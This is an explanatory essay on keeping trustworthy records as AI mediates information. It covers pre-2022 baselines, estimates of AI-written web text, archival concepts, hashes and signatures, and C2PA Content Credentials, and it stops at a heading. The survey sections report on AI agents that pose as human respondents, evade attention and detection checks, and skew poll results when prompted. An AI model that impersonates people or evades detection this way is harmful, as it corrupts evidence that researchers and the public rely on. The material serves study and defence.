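# Keeping trustworthy records of human judgments and events as AI mediates information

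## What oversight needs from a record, and what makes a record trustworthy

A record is a document that someone made or received during an activity and kept as evidence of it, such as a signed letter, a court transcript or a completed survey form. Courts, historians and auditors use records to establish what people did and thought. Since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, AI systems have written, edited, found and summarised a growing share of this material. AI may therefore have already shaped the evidence people need to judge its effect on society. Keeping trustworthy records here means preserving evidence of human judgments and events that AI did not write, alter or select, in a form that outsiders can check.

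Whether a record is authentic, whether its statements are true, and whether people accept it are separate questions. For example, a forged memo can contain true statements, and most people may disbelieve a genuine video.

### Why the comparison has to come from outside

Late in 2026, a parliamentary committee might want to know whether AI assistants have changed how people judge nuclear power. Its staff could collect the year's opinion articles, commission an online survey and search the web for what citizens are writing. If they found more support than they expected, they could not tell why. People may have changed their minds because of assistants, or because of energy prices alone. Or the count may include articles and survey answers that no person wrote, in which case public judgment may not have changed at all.

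AI can stand between the committee and the public in several ways:

- It can write the material. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, estimated that about 24% of crawlable web pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026.
- It can alter what a person made. Murray and Sternfeld (2026), in *Content Authenticity and Provenance in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, raise the hypothetical case of a recorded interview in which software has inserted or deleted whole passages.
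- It can select. A clerk who asks an AI search tool for old letters to the editor might get twenty genuine letters out of nine hundred, with a balance of opinion quite unlike that of the full set.
- It can summarise. Google's AI Overviews, the machine-written summaries above its links, appeared in 43% of search results by mid-2026, up from 15% a year earlier, according to Similarweb figures in TechNews' *Google 從「網路入口」變「終點站」，AI 搜尋繼續改變上網方式* (2026).
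- It can answer questions in the record's place. Google's conversational AI Mode took 6.8% of searches in Similarweb's data for October 2026, as Goodwin (2026) reported in *Google AI Mode usage jumps 478%, driven by AI Overviews*. Someone who asks there what the public thinks of nuclear power may never open a poll.

Opinion pages are a less safe source for the committee than they look. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) found that opinion pieces in the *New York Times*, *Washington Post* and *Wall Street Journal* were 6.4 times as likely as news articles in the same papers to be flagged by an AI detector. Senators, governors and Nobel laureates had signed some of the flagged pieces. A senator who signs a machine-drafted column presumably agrees with it, so the column is still evidence of the senator's position, but it is much weaker evidence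 of how the senator reasons.

Visokay and colleagues put the contamination at 27.5% of pages on the least-linked sites and 11.6% on the most central ones. Pew Research Center's *How much of the internet is written with AI* (2026), which counted only English pages, found signs of AI authorship on about 9% of .com pages and about 1% of .edu and .gov pages. A page's age matters more than its domain. Among pages published after ChatGPT's release, Pew found such signs on over a third. That figure covers only pages with a publication date in their code, which Pew puts at 10% to 15% of a typical sample.

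Researchers disagree about how much AI threatens online surveys. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an automated respondent that passed as human and concluded that a coherent answer no longer implies that a human wrote it. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) replied that this overstates the threat and conflates distinct risks. The figures so far support the reply. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a study that flagged fewer than 1% of some 4,800 responses from 12 survey companies, but about 16% of 400 from a 13th, Amazon Mechanical Turk.

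That could change quickly, because costs are falling. In *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate*, Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues (2026) had nine AI agents each complete the same survey 40 times. The agents built entirely from free components cost only electricity to run, and the others cost between $0.04 and $1.81 per survey. Human participants in the original survey had earned £0.75. Every agent failed at least one detection check, but no single check reliably caught them all.

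So the committee needs something that today's system did not produce, such as the baseline Visokay and colleagues used. They ran their detectors on web pages captured before 2022, when language models had written almost nothing online. A flag on one of those pages is almost certainly a mistake, so the old pages show how often a detector mistakes human writing for AI text. In an invented example, a detector flags 10% of the old pages, 90% of known AI text and 30% of today's pages. If *p* is the true share of today's pages written by AI, then 0.30 = 0.90*p* + 0.10(1 − *p*), and *p* is 25%. The real model lets error rates vary by language, type of site and length of text, but it uses the old pages in the same way.

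The committee would need more than old records. Articles from 2019 show what people wrote before assistants arrived, but other things have changed since then, so differences from today's writing may have other causes. An experiment could provide a different comparison by keeping one group of people away from AI. This would also be outside evidence, as long as the group was not exposed to AI indirectly through newspapers and search results.

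### Who has made this argument

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) warns that people could gradually lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces the human participation that used to keep those systems responsive. The paper proposes measuring this loss but concedes that for many of these systems "we lack external reference points". It suggests, among other remedies, tracking how much widely consumed content comes mainly from people and how much from AI. Tracking that trend requires a dated starting point that nobody can quietly revise, but the paper does not call for protected archives.

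*Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (Guilbeault, Srinivasa Desikan and Evans, 2026) explains why the starting point is being lost. Researchers now measure culture with language models, while models of the same kind also produce writing, advice and persuasion within that culture. The paper compares the result to Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, in that the more precisely the models measure a culture's current state, the worse they predict its future. The physics is only an analogy, but the practical difficulty is real, since a committee that scores articles with a language model may be using one model to grade another's prose.

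*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) formally models a person who takes advice from an AI. It measures disempowerment as *A* − *B*, where *A* is what the person could have achieved alone at the outset and *B* is what they can expect to achieve later, under the AI's influence. Both are valued by the goals the person started with. The measure requires a fixed *A*, and the paper acknowledges an awkward result of this. The person's original abilities remain the baseline even after disuse has worn them down.

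Real data rarely contain an *A*. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) looks for disempowerment in actual conversations with AI assistants, but privacy restrictions limited it to one transcript at a time, and a single transcript seldom shows what the person thought a month before.

*Design Sketches* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, proposes "provenance tracing" to help readers check documents. Software would split a document into separate claims, follow each one through its citations to the original evidence, and score every link on the way. AI answers that give no sources would count as weak evidence, which might push developers towards answers that people can audit. Forethought does not argue for independent archives either, but the scheme depends on the original documents still existing, unaltered, when someone checks them.

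Old human material is also needed for training AI, according to *Model Collapse and the Right to Uncontaminated Human-Generated Data*, because models trained on other models' output deteriorate. The paper likens text from before 2022 to steel made before the first nuclear explosions, and it warns that date stamps are easy to change. *A Use Case Lens on Digital Cultural Heritage* (2025) argues for preserving particular versions of AI systems as well. The committee would want those too, because to learn what an assistant told people about reactors in 2024, it needs the 2024 assistant or a saved log of its answers.

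### What the words mean

Archivists developed most of the vocabulary before generative AI existed. InterPARES, an international research project on preserving electronic records, began in 1999. Duranti and Blanchette set out its definitions in *The Authenticity of Electronic Records*.

Researchers who examined large government and university databases held that a record needs a fixed form, unchanging content and a link to some activity. They found that many of the databases held only data, because the contents kept changing. A chatbot's answer has the same problem, since the next person to ask may get different wording. The answer becomes a record only when someone saves it with its date and circumstances.

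A record is authentic if it is what it purports to be and is free from tampering and corruption. To establish authenticity, an archivist has to show the record's identity (author, addressee, date, and the matter it concerns) and its integrity. A record has integrity if it is complete and unaltered in every way that affects its meaning.

Reliability is how far a reader can trust the record as a statement of fact, and it depends on who made the record and how. Accuracy is the narrower matter of whether the statements match what happened, which a reader judges by checking them against the world. A careless witness can therefore produce a record that is accurate by luck but still unreliable.

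Provenance is the documented origin of a record and the history of its handling and changes. Murray and Sternfeld note that this history is longer for digital files, because it should include the camera, the editing software and every change of format, and that an AI model may now be one of a file's makers. They also note that when archivists vouch for a source's authenticity, they are not vouching for the truth of its content.

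A genuine letter can contain a lie. Say a minister writes to a constituent in 1987 that no safety report on the local reactor exists, while the report is in the minister's own drawer. The letter is authentic and intact, but its central claim is false. It seemed reliable because the minister was well placed to know, which shows that reliability can only be presumed. The letter could mislead a historian of reactor safety, but it is excellent evidence for a historian studying what ministers told the public, who would find the lie the most interesting part.

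Conversely, a transcript can be accurate even though nobody can show that it is authentic. For example, someone posts the text of a 2019 town meeting, and two people who were there confirm every sentence, but nobody knows who typed it, when, or whether a page is missing. The committee could cautiously use it as evidence of what speakers said about the reactor, but not as a sample of how a clerk wrote minutes in 2019, because software might have produced the text last week from an old recording.

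Whether a real photograph with a false caption is authentic depends on what counts as the record. Suppose a newspaper prints an unretouched photograph of a 2014 crowd and captions it as a 2026 protest. The photograph alone is authentic, but the photograph and caption together are not an authentic record, because the claimed date and event are wrong. Any test that examines only the image file will miss this error.

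### Hashes, signatures and certificates

Software can test part of what makes a record trustworthy, starting with whether a file has changed. A hash function converts a file of any size into a short string, called a hash, and the same input always gives the same hash. If a file's hash differs from the one recorded earlier, the file has changed. SHA-256, a common hash function, always produces 64 characters. The hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba5fb0a30e and the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db32271fe25, which anyone can confirm on a home computer. A good function makes it impractical to construct a second file that matches an existing file's hash, or to craft two different files with the same hash. Researchers have crafted such pairs for two older functions, MD5 and SHA-1. The choice of function therefore matters, because someone who prepares such a pair could have one file hashed and later swap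 in the other unnoticed.

Suppose the committee obtains 1,000 interview transcripts from 2019, along with a list of their hashes that a library recorded that year. Staff recompute the hashes. If a file's hash matches, the file is the same, bit for bit, as when the library recorded its hash. If it doesn't, something changed, but the hash can't show whether the change was a forged answer or a harmless conversion to a newer file format. This test is stricter than archival integrity, since Duranti and Blanchette allow the underlying bits to change as long as the message and its required form do not. An archive that converts a file therefore has to document the conversion and record a new hash.

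A hash also doesn't show who approved a file. A digital signature ties the file to a signer using two linked numbers, a secret key that the signer guards and a public key that anyone may have. The signer's software computes the file's hash and combines it with the secret key to produce the signature. The reader's software then checks whether the signature matches the file and the public key. If it does, someone with the secret key signed this exact file, though that person could be a thief who stole the key.

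The reader still has to know whose key it is. A certificate is a statement, digitally signed by an issuer, that a public key belongs to a particular person or organisation for a stated period. The reader's software checks the issuer's signature with the issuer's own public key. That key may depend on another certificate, so the software repeats the check until it reaches an issuer on a list it already accepts. Web browsers do this whenever they open a secure site, and the Content Credentials standard applies the same method to photographs and video. How far the reader can rely on the result depends on how well the list was chosen and how carefully each issuer checked identities.

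No step in this chain checks whether the content is true or whether a person wrote it, so the senator can sign the machine-drafted column and the signature will verify. InterPARES's *Principles and Criteria* states that a signature can support someone vouching for a record at a given moment, but is not sufficient proof of the record's identity and integrity over the long term.

### Checks that a distrustful outsider can repeat

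A record is independently verifiable when someone who trusts neither its owner nor the AI developer can repeat the check and reach the same result. That person needs the record or a faithful copy, a published method with tools they can run, and something to compare against that the owner cannot rewrite. If a university keeps its 2019 transcripts and the list of their hashes on one server, for example, an administrator who edits a transcript can also update the list, and every check will pass. A second copy of the list, held by another institution since 2019, would expose the change.

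Duranti and Blanchette list several ways to verify a doubtful record: comparing it with copies kept elsewhere, analysing the text, studying the system's logs, or asking a trusted third party to testify. Comparison with outside copies suits a distrustful checker best, because the logs usually belong to the owner and testimony requires trusting one more person. The checker must still trust at least their own computer and whoever kept the other copy, but no single party should be able to falsify both the record and the copy.

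Privacy can make it hard for outsiders to check a record. Nobody can simply publish people's conversations with an AI assistant, so an outsider may have to trust what whoever holds the logs says about them.

The survey dispute shows why outsiders need to be able to run the test. The survey company Prolific funded the study that found so few AI responses, and the study relied on Prolific's own detection tool. In a trial, that tool caught all 125 surveys that AI had completed and wrongly flagged none of the 124 that people had. Westwood told Retraction Watch that nobody can verify the study's claims because Prolific has not let outside researchers use the tool, and pointed to Prolific's financial stake in the outcome. The finding may well be right, but a sceptic can more easily check the estimate by Visokay and colleagues, who took their pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web,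 and scored them with a detector that anyone can download.

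## Choosing which records to keep for comparison

The committee studying nuclear power cannot keep every record, so it has to decide which comparisons it will want to make. It could use records of events to check whether a reactor leaked or electricity bills doubled during the period. It could use records of human judgments, such as opinion surveys, court decisions, expert reviews and reference works, to check whether people's views changed, and records of AI output to check whether assistants gave advice that could have changed them. If it kept only some of these records, the committee could describe a change but would struggle to explain it.

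### The context each record needs

A record of an event can easily mislead readers when an archive separates it from its corrections. *Why Pre-AI Content Could Become Media's Most Valuable Asset* (Pant, 2025) gives an invented example in which a local paper reports in April 2019 that 300 people attended a council hearing, and an editor corrects the figure to 30 the next day. The archive needs both versions, their dates and the link between them, because the original alone would preserve a mistake as fact and the corrected page alone would not show what readers first learned. It also needs to distinguish those dates from the files' export date. Permissions also matter, because a library may have the right to store an article but not to republish it.

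For a survey, the committee should keep the exact questions in their order, the answer options, the interview dates, the individual answers, and a record of how the pollster found respondents and how many people declined. New wording alone can make opinion appear to change. If 45% of people supported "new nuclear plants" in 2021 and 55% supported "new nuclear plants to cut carbon emissions" in 2026, nobody could tell how much of the rise came from the added words. Long-running surveys reduce this problem by repeating their questions, as the General Social Survey has done in the United States since 1972. New rounds should also ask whether respondents have consulted an AI assistant about the subject, because nobody can reliably reconstruct that later.

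Courts usually publish their reasons, but many other bodies record little more than a verdict. If an expert panel called a reactor design "acceptable" in 2021, a later reader may not know whether it meant safe to build or only worth further study. In *Record Sufficiency*, Brandes (2026) argues that a later reader should be able to explain a decision, see how far it applies, work through it again and challenge it. To allow this, the record needs to state who decided, by what rule, on what evidence and with what limits. Brandes examined 25 published statements in which online platforms gave reasons for restricting content, as EU law requires. Eighteen had no free text explaining why the content fell under the rule. A language model graded the statements and Brandes checked the grading, so the count is rough. Even a complete record can be false and still pass every automatic check Brandes proposes.

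Reference works need version dates, because an encyclopaedia entry shows what its editors accepted at one moment. Labelled datasets, in which people have sorted texts or images into categories, need each person's label as well as the majority label. They also need the labelling instructions and a note of whether the labellers saw a machine's suggestion first, because a reviewer who corrects a machine's label may reach a different answer from one who starts with a blank form.

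### Why 2022 is the usual cut-off

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. According to Visokay and colleagues, the share of web pages with AI text grew by about 0.2 percentage points a year from January 2019 to February 2023, by 4.6 points a year from then until January 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that. To check the older pages, they ran a commercial detector, Pangram 4, on 20,100 pages captured before 2022, and it flagged two.

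In March 2023 the British programmer John Graham-Cumming set up a website listing collections from before this change and compared them to low-background steel. The artist and programmer Kyle McDonald had made a similar comparison five days after ChatGPT's release. Electronic Design's *Why Pre-Nuclear Steel Matters for Ultra-Sensitive Radiation Detectors* explains that fallout from nuclear weapons tests contaminated newly made steel, so people building very sensitive instruments sought metal made before 1945. Pant describes how part of the hull of the battleship USS Indiana was used in a shielded room for measuring radioactivity in the human body.

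Manufacturers can now make low-background steel from scratch, so physicists no longer depend on old ships. People can likewise still write and judge without AI, so the supply of human records did not end in 2022. But nobody can measure how much of a paragraph came from a machine as confidently as they can measure the radioactivity of a steel plate. A new human record therefore needs evidence of how someone made it. Old records are attractive mainly because their dates supply some of that evidence with little extra work.

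Graham-Cumming's list includes a copy of Wikipedia from August 2022. The committee could use it to see how the encyclopaedia explained reactor safety three months before ChatGPT appeared. That would show what volunteer editors had left in the articles, but not what the public believed.

Another well-known baseline is wordfreq, a database of how often words appear in many languages. Its creator, Robyn Speer, announced in 2024 that she would stop updating it. Koebler reported in *Project Analyzing Human Language Usage Shuts Down* that she doubted that "anyone has reliable information about post-2021 language used by humans." In her own notice, *Why wordfreq will not be updated*, Speer also wrote that she did not want her work to benefit generative AI. Collecting large amounts of text used to seem harmless, she explained, but people now suspect that anyone doing it is training an AI model. Anyone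 building a newer baseline will face the same suspicion, and some publishers already block web archives.

These baselines end at different dates, and the right date depends on the use. Visokay and colleagues end theirs at the close of 2021 to measure their detectors' mistakes. GPT-2 and GPT-3 had already produced some web text by then, but they treat the amount as negligible. The committee could reasonably use surveys up to November 2022 as its baseline for studying how assistants affect opinion, since few people had a general-purpose chatbot to consult before then.

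### What an old date leaves open

Automated text predates ChatGPT. Pant notes that the Associated Press was publishing automated reports on company earnings by 2015. Google launched a free translation service in 2006, so a page from 2015 in a small language may be an unedited machine translation. A bot wrote most of the articles in the Cebuano edition of Wikipedia, so the August 2022 copy would be a poor sample of how Cebuano speakers write.

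Spam also predates AI assistants, although it was once easier to identify, according to Koebler's report. Search rankings affected how people wrote, too. In a forum thread that tomthe opened about Speer's notice, one commenter argued that Google's ranking had already polluted the web with repeated keywords and single-sentence paragraphs. An anonymous comment is weak evidence, but the incentive was real, and ranking systems also helped decide which pages people read. Comparing 2021 with 2026 therefore means comparing the influence of AI assistants with that of search engines and social media feeds, and it cannot show what people would think without any algorithm.

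Old collections also leave many people out, and removing AI text from a collection does not fix that. Common Crawl, which supplied the pages for several of the estimates below, collects only publicly accessible pages, so it probably underrepresents sites with paywalls or logins, as Pew Research Center notes. People who never wrote online are missing from it. A newspaper's letters page shows only the opinions of people who wrote in and whose letters an editor chose.

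Baselines also go out of date. A survey from 2021 predates Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine and the rise in energy prices that followed, both of which gave people reasons to reconsider nuclear power. A word list that stops in 2021 lacks every word coined since, so someone using it might mistake new human slang for machine influence. The committee would do better to keep a series of dated collections than a single fixed one, and to add new ones every year in which contributors say how they used AI.

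### How much web text AI now produces

Recent estimates of the share of online text written by AI range from 10% to about 50%, largely because they count different things. The marketing firm Graphite, in *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, counted newly published articles. Dolezal, Alam, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, counted newly published websites. Pew Research Center and Visokay and colleagues counted everything online at a given moment, including pages that people wrote years ago.

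| Study | Sample | Share with AI text |
|---|---|---|
| Graphite | New articles found through Common Crawl | 49.9% mainly AI-generated, early 2026 |
| Dolezal and colleagues | Websites published 2022–2025, found through the Internet Archive | 35% of new sites |
| Pew Research Center | 490,000 English pages from 49 Common Crawl snapshots | 10% of all pages in July 2026; 35% of dated pages published since ChatGPT |
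| Visokay and colleagues | 5.1 million pages in all languages from 71 Common Crawl snapshots | 24% of all pages in August 2026; 32.8% of English-only pages |

Graphite found that the AI share of new articles had stayed near half for five quarters, while Visokay and colleagues found growth speeding up. Both can be right, because if half of each year's new articles come from AI, the AI share of the whole web keeps rising as new pages join the old ones. That does not fully explain the acceleration, but the studies also differ in what they count as AI text. Graphite counted articles that were mainly AI-generated, whereas Visokay and colleagues included human writing that AI had edited.

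The detectors make different mistakes as well. Briefly's *The web is still mostly written by humans, study finds* reports that Surfer, the detector Graphite used for its first study, had an error rate of 4.2% in Graphite's own test. Dolezal and colleagues also used an automatic detector. Pew and Visokay's team both used Open Pangram, a free model that scores text for signs of AI writing. It flagged about 1% of pages in Pew's samples from before ChatGPT. Visokay's team used different settings, and the model flagged 4.5% of English-only pages from before 2022 in their sample and 28.5% of pages that mixed English with another language. The false alarms clustered on particular sites, which suggests that page templates triggered some of them.

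Detectors also miss AI text. Visokay's team estimated that Open Pangram catches about 72.5% of fully AI-generated text in English but only 36.3% of AI text in other languages. The team corrected for both false positives and missed AI text, and added a second detector, Binoculars, for English pages. Pew, by contrast, reported the uncorrected share of pages flagged.

This difference in method does not explain why one study found AI text on 10% of English pages and the other on 32.8%. If Open Pangram wrongly flags 1% of human pages and catches 72.5% of AI pages, Pew's 10% becomes (0.10 − 0.01) / (0.725 − 0.01), or about 13%. Pew's settings may have caught a smaller share of AI pages than this assumes. Visokay's team also left out pages with fewer than 500 characters of main text and weighted its sample differently. Until someone runs both methods on the same pages, the committee should treat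 the AI share as uncertain by a factor of two or three. All four studies found that the share has grown a great deal since 2022.

None of these detectors can prove where a particular document came from. In October 2026 the Caine Prize for African Writing put its winning story under review after a journalist reported that a commercial detector had flagged nearly all of it. The author denies using AI. A committee that accepted or rejected records based on a detector's score would face many such disputes and discard work by human writers whose style resembles a model's. Drafts, notes and dated correspondence would be better evidence.

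### Collecting new human judgments

Opinion surveys are the obvious way to keep a baseline current, and Westwood's paper in *PNAS* is the best-known warning about them. Westwood built an automated respondent that used a language model, usually OpenAI's o4-mini, prompted with an invented person's age, education, income and home state, along with a memory of its earlier answers. A separate part of the program could read the survey page, move the mouse and type with plausible errors. Westwood used a single prompt of about 500 words for all the tests.

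The program made 10 mistakes in 6,000 attempts at attention checks, the questions researchers use to catch careless respondents. It also declined 97.7% of the tasks researchers use to expose AI because few people can do them, such as reciting the US Constitution. Adding an instruction never to answer negatively about China cut the share of answers naming China as America's main military rival from 86.3% to 11.7%. Westwood calculated that between 10 and 52 biased responses would have reversed the apparent leader in each of seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 presidential campaign, which averaged about 1,600 respondents. Completing a survey cost about $0.05, and the typical payment for one was $1.50.

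The experiment did not show agents getting into real surveys. To save time, Westwood had the model generate its answers without the slower page-handling software. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, point out that an agent on a managed panel would also need an account, a believable history and a way to avoid detection over many surveys. Westwood posted the code that generates the answers and withheld only the scripts that submit them, so outsiders can repeat much of the work, though Rothschild and colleagues complain that the code was withheld. *PNAS* rejected the reply. One of the reply's authors works for Prolific, and another used to advise the company.

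In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) looked for AI agents answering surveys on seven online platforms. They first gave 12 detection tests to 211 people in person and to a range of AI agents, then kept the five tests that nearly all the people passed and many agents failed. One checked for unnatural typing, and another hid instructions in transparent text that software would read but a person would not see. Of the people tested in person, 2.4% failed at least one of the five tests. Online, the failure rate ranged from 6.0% on Prolific to 41.0% on Amazon Mechanical Turk. The difference between Prolific and the in-person group was small enough to be due to chance.

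People online may paste text or look up answers, so failing a test does not prove that an AI answered. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes an earlier investigation of Mechanical Turk, in which Leib Litman and colleagues showed suspected bots pictures of objects that have different names in American and Indian English. About 96% gave the Indian names, such as "brinjal" for eggplant, and video interviews confirmed that real people were using such accounts. Litman co-founded CloudResearch, which sells survey samples.

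The Prolific-funded study, *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, found less AI than Zhang and colleagues did, and nearly all of it was on Mechanical Turk. According to Retraction Watch, the study recruited only participants with high approval ratings, which may explain part of the difference. Both studies suggest that platform choice matters a great deal and that Westwood's scenario had not become common on the better platforms.

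Capable agents could still go undetected. Outside experts built six agents without seeing Zhang and colleagues' survey, and the tests caught all of them. A seventh designer, who knew every test, built an agent that passed all the tests it attempted. It took nearly three times as long as a person and cost $6.23 to run on a survey that paid $1. That loss deters people who want the payment, but it would do little to discourage a government trying to shift a poll.

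People who use AI to help with their own answers are harder to deal with. Westwood cites a 2024 sample in which 34.3% of Prolific participants said they had used AI on open-ended questions. In a pilot described in *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research*, 45% of participants copied or pasted text on a page with an open-ended question, though this alone does not prove they used AI. *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* warns that AI-assisted answers look human but carry a model's distortions.

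Researchers have several defences, each with a cost:

- Face-to-face interviews make AI respondents "virtually nonexistent", according to *Public opinion trends in American society*, which discusses the General Social Survey and the American National Election Studies. Interviewers are expensive, however, and the Prolific study's lead author told Retraction Watch that in-person samples are typically less diverse than online ones.
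- Random selection by home address keeps out people who sign up to cheat. In Pew Research Center's *Q&A* (2026), the centre's head of methods estimates that a cheat could earn $30,000 a month from open surveys but only $22 from Pew's panel, whose members receive an average of $11 a survey and answer fewer than two a month. Recruiting by letter takes much more time and labour, and a member can still ask an assistant for help at home.
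- Identity checks make fake accounts harder to create. CloudResearch requires government ID and a matching selfie for its Connect panel. Verasight, in *Solving the "existential threat of large language models to online survey research"* (2025), describes checking phone numbers and public records. These are the vendors' own accounts, and 10.8% of Connect respondents and 8.6% of Verasight's still failed at least one of Zhang and colleagues' tests. Identity checks also intrude on privacy, and the verified person can hand the survey to an agent afterwards.
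- Software that locks the screen, as in some standardised exams, could prevent AI help during a survey. Westwood thinks this is probably unworkable, because so many people answer on their phones.

Harder test questions exclude people with less education and those answering in a second language. They look cheaper than a good panel, but paying more for the panel may save money in the end. The Prolific-funded study found that panels that recruit their own members were the most economical once researchers discarded poor responses, although Prolific sells samples and has an interest in that conclusion.

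The committee could put the same questions to a few hundred people in person and several thousand online, then use the in-person answers to check the online ones. In a similar comparison by Zhang and colleagues, Mechanical Turk respondents rated the use of AI in surveys as more ethical than in-person respondents did (2.33 against 0.86), but the difference was no longer statistically significant after the researchers removed responses that had failed a test.

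Even a face-to-face interview establishes only that a person gave the answer. The person may have formed the opinion during a year of conversations with an assistant, and that influence is what the committee wants to study. To interpret the answer, the committee needs to know what assistants were telling people that year.

### Saving what AI systems tell people

Mark Graham, who directs the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine, is among those who think that AI output needs archiving most. The argument is that many institutions already hold copies of the old web, while an AI assistant's answer usually reaches one person and leaves no public record. Historians may find it easier to recover Wikipedia's 2022 articles on reactors than chatbots' 2026 answers about them.

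An AI system can answer the same question differently each time, so archivists cannot capture its answers by copying a single page, as they do with web pages. An answer can depend on the user's wording, location and earlier conversations, on what the system finds when it searches the web, and on randomness in the model. Developers also change their models, sometimes without renaming the product. A useful record therefore includes the full conversation, the date, the product and model version, the settings, any sources the answer cited, and whatever the system had stored about the user.

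Comparison also requires saving many replies to the same question. Suppose an assistant recommends nuclear power in 30% of its replies to a certain question. The committee could learn almost nothing about that rate from one saved reply. With 100 independent replies, the margin of error would be about 1.96 × √(0.3 × 0.7 / 100), or nine percentage points either way. The committee would have to repeat this for each assistant, each important version and each type of user it cared about.

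Graham's approach is to put many topical questions to chatbots every day and save the questions with the answers. This produces a dated series that outsiders can study, but archivists choose the questions, and a new account may receive different answers from one with two years of history. Researchers can get closer to what people saw by asking them for access to their browsing data. In Pew Research Center's *What Web Browsing Data Tells Us About How AI Appears Online* (2025), one month of such data showed that around six in ten respondents had visited a search page with an AI-generated summary. Browsing data is less useful for studying private conversations in apps.

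WildChat, a public dataset, contains about a million conversations that users agreed to share in return for free access to ChatGPT. People who accept such an offer may not resemble other users, and they may avoid sensitive subjects. Developers hold far more complete logs, but they keep most of them closed because of privacy rules and commercial interests, and they may delete them. The committee could ask developers to preserve old model versions and let approved researchers query them. This would reveal the models' general tendencies without exposing anyone's conversations, but it would not show what a particular person read.

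A committee with little money should first save the records that will disappear soonest. These include this month's AI answers, this year's survey responses, and older records such as the 2019 transcripts that exist only on a struggling local newspaper's server. The August 2022 copy of Wikipedia can wait because other people already have it.

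## Signing new material when it is made

The best time to collect evidence of how a record was made is when someone makes it, because the facts are hard to establish years later. Content Credentials is the main open standard for collecting such evidence for photographs, video and audio. A camera or program attaches a signed statement of origin to a file, and each program that later changes the file can add its own statement.

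The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) writes the standard. According to its announcements, Adobe, Arm, the BBC, Intel, Microsoft and Truepic founded it in February 2021, and Google, OpenAI, Meta, Amazon, Sony and TikTok have since joined its steering committee. By July 2026 it had more than 500 members and 6,000 affiliates (C2PA, *A New Implementation Guide for Content Credentials*, 2026).

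### One photograph from capture to publication

Suppose a newspaper photographer covers a protest outside a nuclear power station with a camera that supports C2PA's *Content Credentials* standard, and a parliamentary committee later wants the picture as evidence of how many people came. Version 2.3 of the technical specification, which C2PA launched in February 2026, sets out what the camera has to do. C2PA's July white paper, *Use of Content Credentials to Identify Synthetic and Non Synthetic Content* (2026), already cites version 2.4, which keeps the same basic structure.

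When the photographer presses the shutter, the camera creates a set of statements about the picture, which C2PA calls assertions. One is a record of actions, which states how and when the file was created and the kind of source, in this case a camera. Others can give the camera model or contain a thumbnail. One must contain a hash of the image data, called a hard binding because it ties the statements to one exact file. The specification lists 20 standard kinds of assertion but requires only the record of actions and the hard binding, as C2PA (2025) explained in a paper answering its critics.

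The camera then lists the assertions in a document called the claim, with a hash of each one. The claim separates statements the signer stands behind from those that came from other sources, such as a caption the photographer typed. The signer is responsible for GPS coordinates only if the camera copies them into an assertion. If they appear only in the photo's ordinary metadata, the signer is not responsible for them, even when the hard binding protects them against later changes.

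Next the camera signs the claim with its secret key and adds its certificate. The claim contains the hashes of the assertions, and one assertion contains the hash of the picture, so this one signature protects the claim, the assertions and the picture. If the camera is online, it can ask a timestamping authority, an outside service, to confirm that the signature existed by that moment. Without a timestamp, the credential stops being valid when the certificate expires. A photographer who has no connection can add a timestamp later if the certificate has not expired, but keeping timestamps checkable for decades takes further work.

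The camera packs the assertions, claim and signature into what C2PA calls a manifest, known in everyday use as a "Content Credential", and embeds it in the picture file. A hash of the whole file would have to cover the manifest that contains the hash, so the camera leaves the manifest's part of the file out of the calculation. C2PA recommends leaving out only one section where possible, because an attacker could try to insert material into the parts that the hash does not cover.

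At the newspaper, an editor crops the picture and brightens it. The editing program checks the camera's manifest and records the result. It then writes a second manifest that names the camera's file as its parent, lists the changes and contains a hash of the new version. The program signs this manifest with its own key. If the editor used a generative tool to remove a lamp post, the program should label that step as AI work and can mark the affected area. The camera's manifest stays in the file alongside the new one.

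A reader of the edited file can check only the newest hash against the picture, because the original pixels are gone. The reader has to rely on the editing program's list of changes to know how the original was edited. If the editor cropped out half the crowd, the manifest might record only that the picture was cropped. The newspaper therefore needs to keep the original file, and the committee should ask for it.

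Finally, the newspaper exports a smaller copy for its website. This changes the image data, so the copy needs a new hash and another manifest. If the website then recompresses the picture with software that does not support the standard, the hash will no longer match or the manifest will disappear.

Soft bindings can help to recover a lost manifest. One kind is an invisible watermark, a pattern hidden in the pixels that can contain a reference to a stored copy of the manifest. The other is a fingerprint, which software computes from the visible content, so a resized copy gives the same or a very similar result. A reader can use either to search a repository for the manifest. A match shows that the picture is related to the signed one, but the two may differ, since a fingerprint can still match after a small change such as the removal of a person from the crowd. The reader still has to compare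 the picture with the original. C2PA does not allow a soft binding to replace a hard one.

### Checking the credential

A reader's software, which C2PA calls a validator, starts by checking the signature. It traces the certificate to an issuer on its trust list, checks that the certificate was in date when the camera signed, and recomputes the hashes. Roughly, a manifest is well-formed if it has the right structure, valid if it also passes the tests for tampering, and trusted if the signer's certificate also traces back to a list the validator accepts.

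| What someone does after signing | What the validator finds |
|---|---|
| Changes a few pixels | The picture does not match its hash |
| Changes the capture time in an assertion | The assertion does not match its hash in the claim |
| Changes the claim as well, so that the hashes agree | The signature fails |
| Signs everything again with a home-made certificate | The signer is not on the trust list |
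| Deletes the whole manifest | No credential |
| Prints the picture above a false caption | No problem |

Deleting the manifest takes the least effort and leaves a file that looks like any other unsigned picture. Most genuine pictures have no credential either, so the committee could not treat a missing credential as a sign of forgery.

### Who gets to sign

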